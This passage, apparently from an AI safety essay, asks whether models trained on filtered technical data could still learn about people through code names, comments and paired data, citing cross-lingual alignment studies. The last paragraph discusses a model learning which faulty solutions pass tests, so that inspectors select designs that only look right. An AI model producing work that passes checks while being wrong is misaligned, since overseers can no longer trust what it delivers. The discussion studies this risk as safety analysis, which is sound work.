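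Technical knowledge could rule out a reading in which ice melts when it gets colder, but it could hardly rule out one in which people thank those who insult them. The common ground would therefore be reasonably large for chemistry and close to zero for social life, where the whale theory would guarantee very little. Applying the theory in this direction is speculative, since its languages are much simpler than real ones.

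Another obstacle is that a single conversation usually contains far less text than researchers used to align word vectors or text models. Their programs could also adjust a map over many rounds, and Dufter and Schütze found that their model aligned its two languages only late in training, when its predictions had almost stopped improving. None of these experiments tested whether a network with fixed weights could find such an alignment while reading a prompt. Large language models can pick up some new patterns from a prompt, so it might be possible.

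Accidental pairs would be common here and would make a large difference. People who ask technical questions put words next to formulas, headings above columns of measurements, and descriptions next to code. Each pair links a human expression to something the model already represents. Small numbers of known pairs greatly helped match distant languages, and images with captions. A model could therefore learn "boiling point" or "density" quickly, much as people learn words from examples.

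It could then use those words to make sense of their neighbours. "Dose" is close to "patient", and "patient" is close to "pain". But each step away from the technical words relies less on the model's original knowledge and more on the patterns in what people write. By the time the model reaches "promise", it would be learning about people from human text in the usual way. Developers could limit this by restricting the text it sees, but that would also make it less useful.

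### If technical data already contain traces of people

Real technical data contain traces of the people who produced them. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky removed the comments from their Java code to keep out natural language, but the sample they print still contains names like "result" and "coordFactor". They gave each language a separate vocabulary, so these names couldn't help with Spanish. A model trained on ordinary code wouldn't have its vocabulary separated this way, so such names could help it.

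Some traces concern only the technical subject. A programmer who calls a variable "sum" gives the model a word paired with the operation of adding. Other traces concern people, such as the users, salaries and birth dates in business software, which might also have a rule that one user can't read another's messages. From enough of this code, a model could learn that there are many users, that they get older, and that some of them can't see certain information. It would still learn little about people, and nothing about why they keep secrets.

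Measurements can contain traces of human habits too. Electricity demand rises in the morning, falls at night and differs at weekends. A model that predicts demand well would represent a weekly rhythm that matches those habits. Without other data, it might treat the rhythm as a property of power stations. These examples are inferred from what such data would allow, not observed in a trained model.

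In this situation the same network trains on both sides, so we can no longer use the two-sides argument to rule out leakage. A small share of linked data can also have a large effect, as the few documents with translations did in the experiments by Shao's group. Wu and colleagues created links deliberately by replacing some training words, at most 15% of those in a batch, with dictionary translations. Accuracy rose from 68.3% to 72.1% for Chinese, but only from 73.6% to 74.0% for French, so extra links seem to matter more when the two sides are less similar.

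However, removing 99% of the comments from a billion lines of code could still leave a great many. A single commented formula would be unlikely to help a model relate its structures to human ones, but millions of comments would contain as much human writing as a small library. How much the model learns about people would then depend on the content of the comments. "Convert to kelvin" is a good label for a calculation. A model could learn something about people from "The customer complained again", but that comment doesn't link a technical structure to complaining, because the code beside it may only round a number.

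### How far could leakage go?

The argument for leakage is that networks have needed little deliberate help to connect separate sets of data. They have aligned English with Hindi and Chinese without shared words, and have made some use of unpaired text when learning from images. Even separate networks can have compatible structures. Technical data from the real world will nearly always contain some words and some links, and perfect filtering would be difficult. A system much more capable than BERT might also exploit clues that these small models missed. Developers who remove human text and assume that the model knows nothing about people are relying on an untested claim.

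However, the successful experiments all used datasets that had a lot in common. Hindi and English speakers both write about families, food and politics, and the television clips included dialogue. Reversing one language's word order was enough to prevent alignment with an otherwise identical language, and texts about cars did not help with photographs of scenes. The evidence for leakage is therefore much weaker for concepts about people than for the physical and mathematical concepts that both datasets share.

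The argument that a model could not do this by itself seems stronger if its training data has been carefully filtered, at least for belief, intention and emotion. With ordinary code, some leakage is likely because names and comments contain human language, though "leakage" may be the wrong word when the developers have left that language in the data.

Even a thin set of human traces could matter for the safety argument, because technical data contain a lot of information about how people check technical work. Code comes with tests, and a record of corrections shows which mistakes the tests missed. A model could learn from these which faulty solutions tend to pass, without having a concept of a person being fooled. Kumar and Garrabrant recognise a related problem, which is that people who reject and debug systems whose designs look wrong may eventually select a system whose designs only look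 right, even if that system has no model of people. They expect the pressure towards such designs to be weaker than in a system that models its inspectors directly, but training data full of tests and corrections might reduce the difference.
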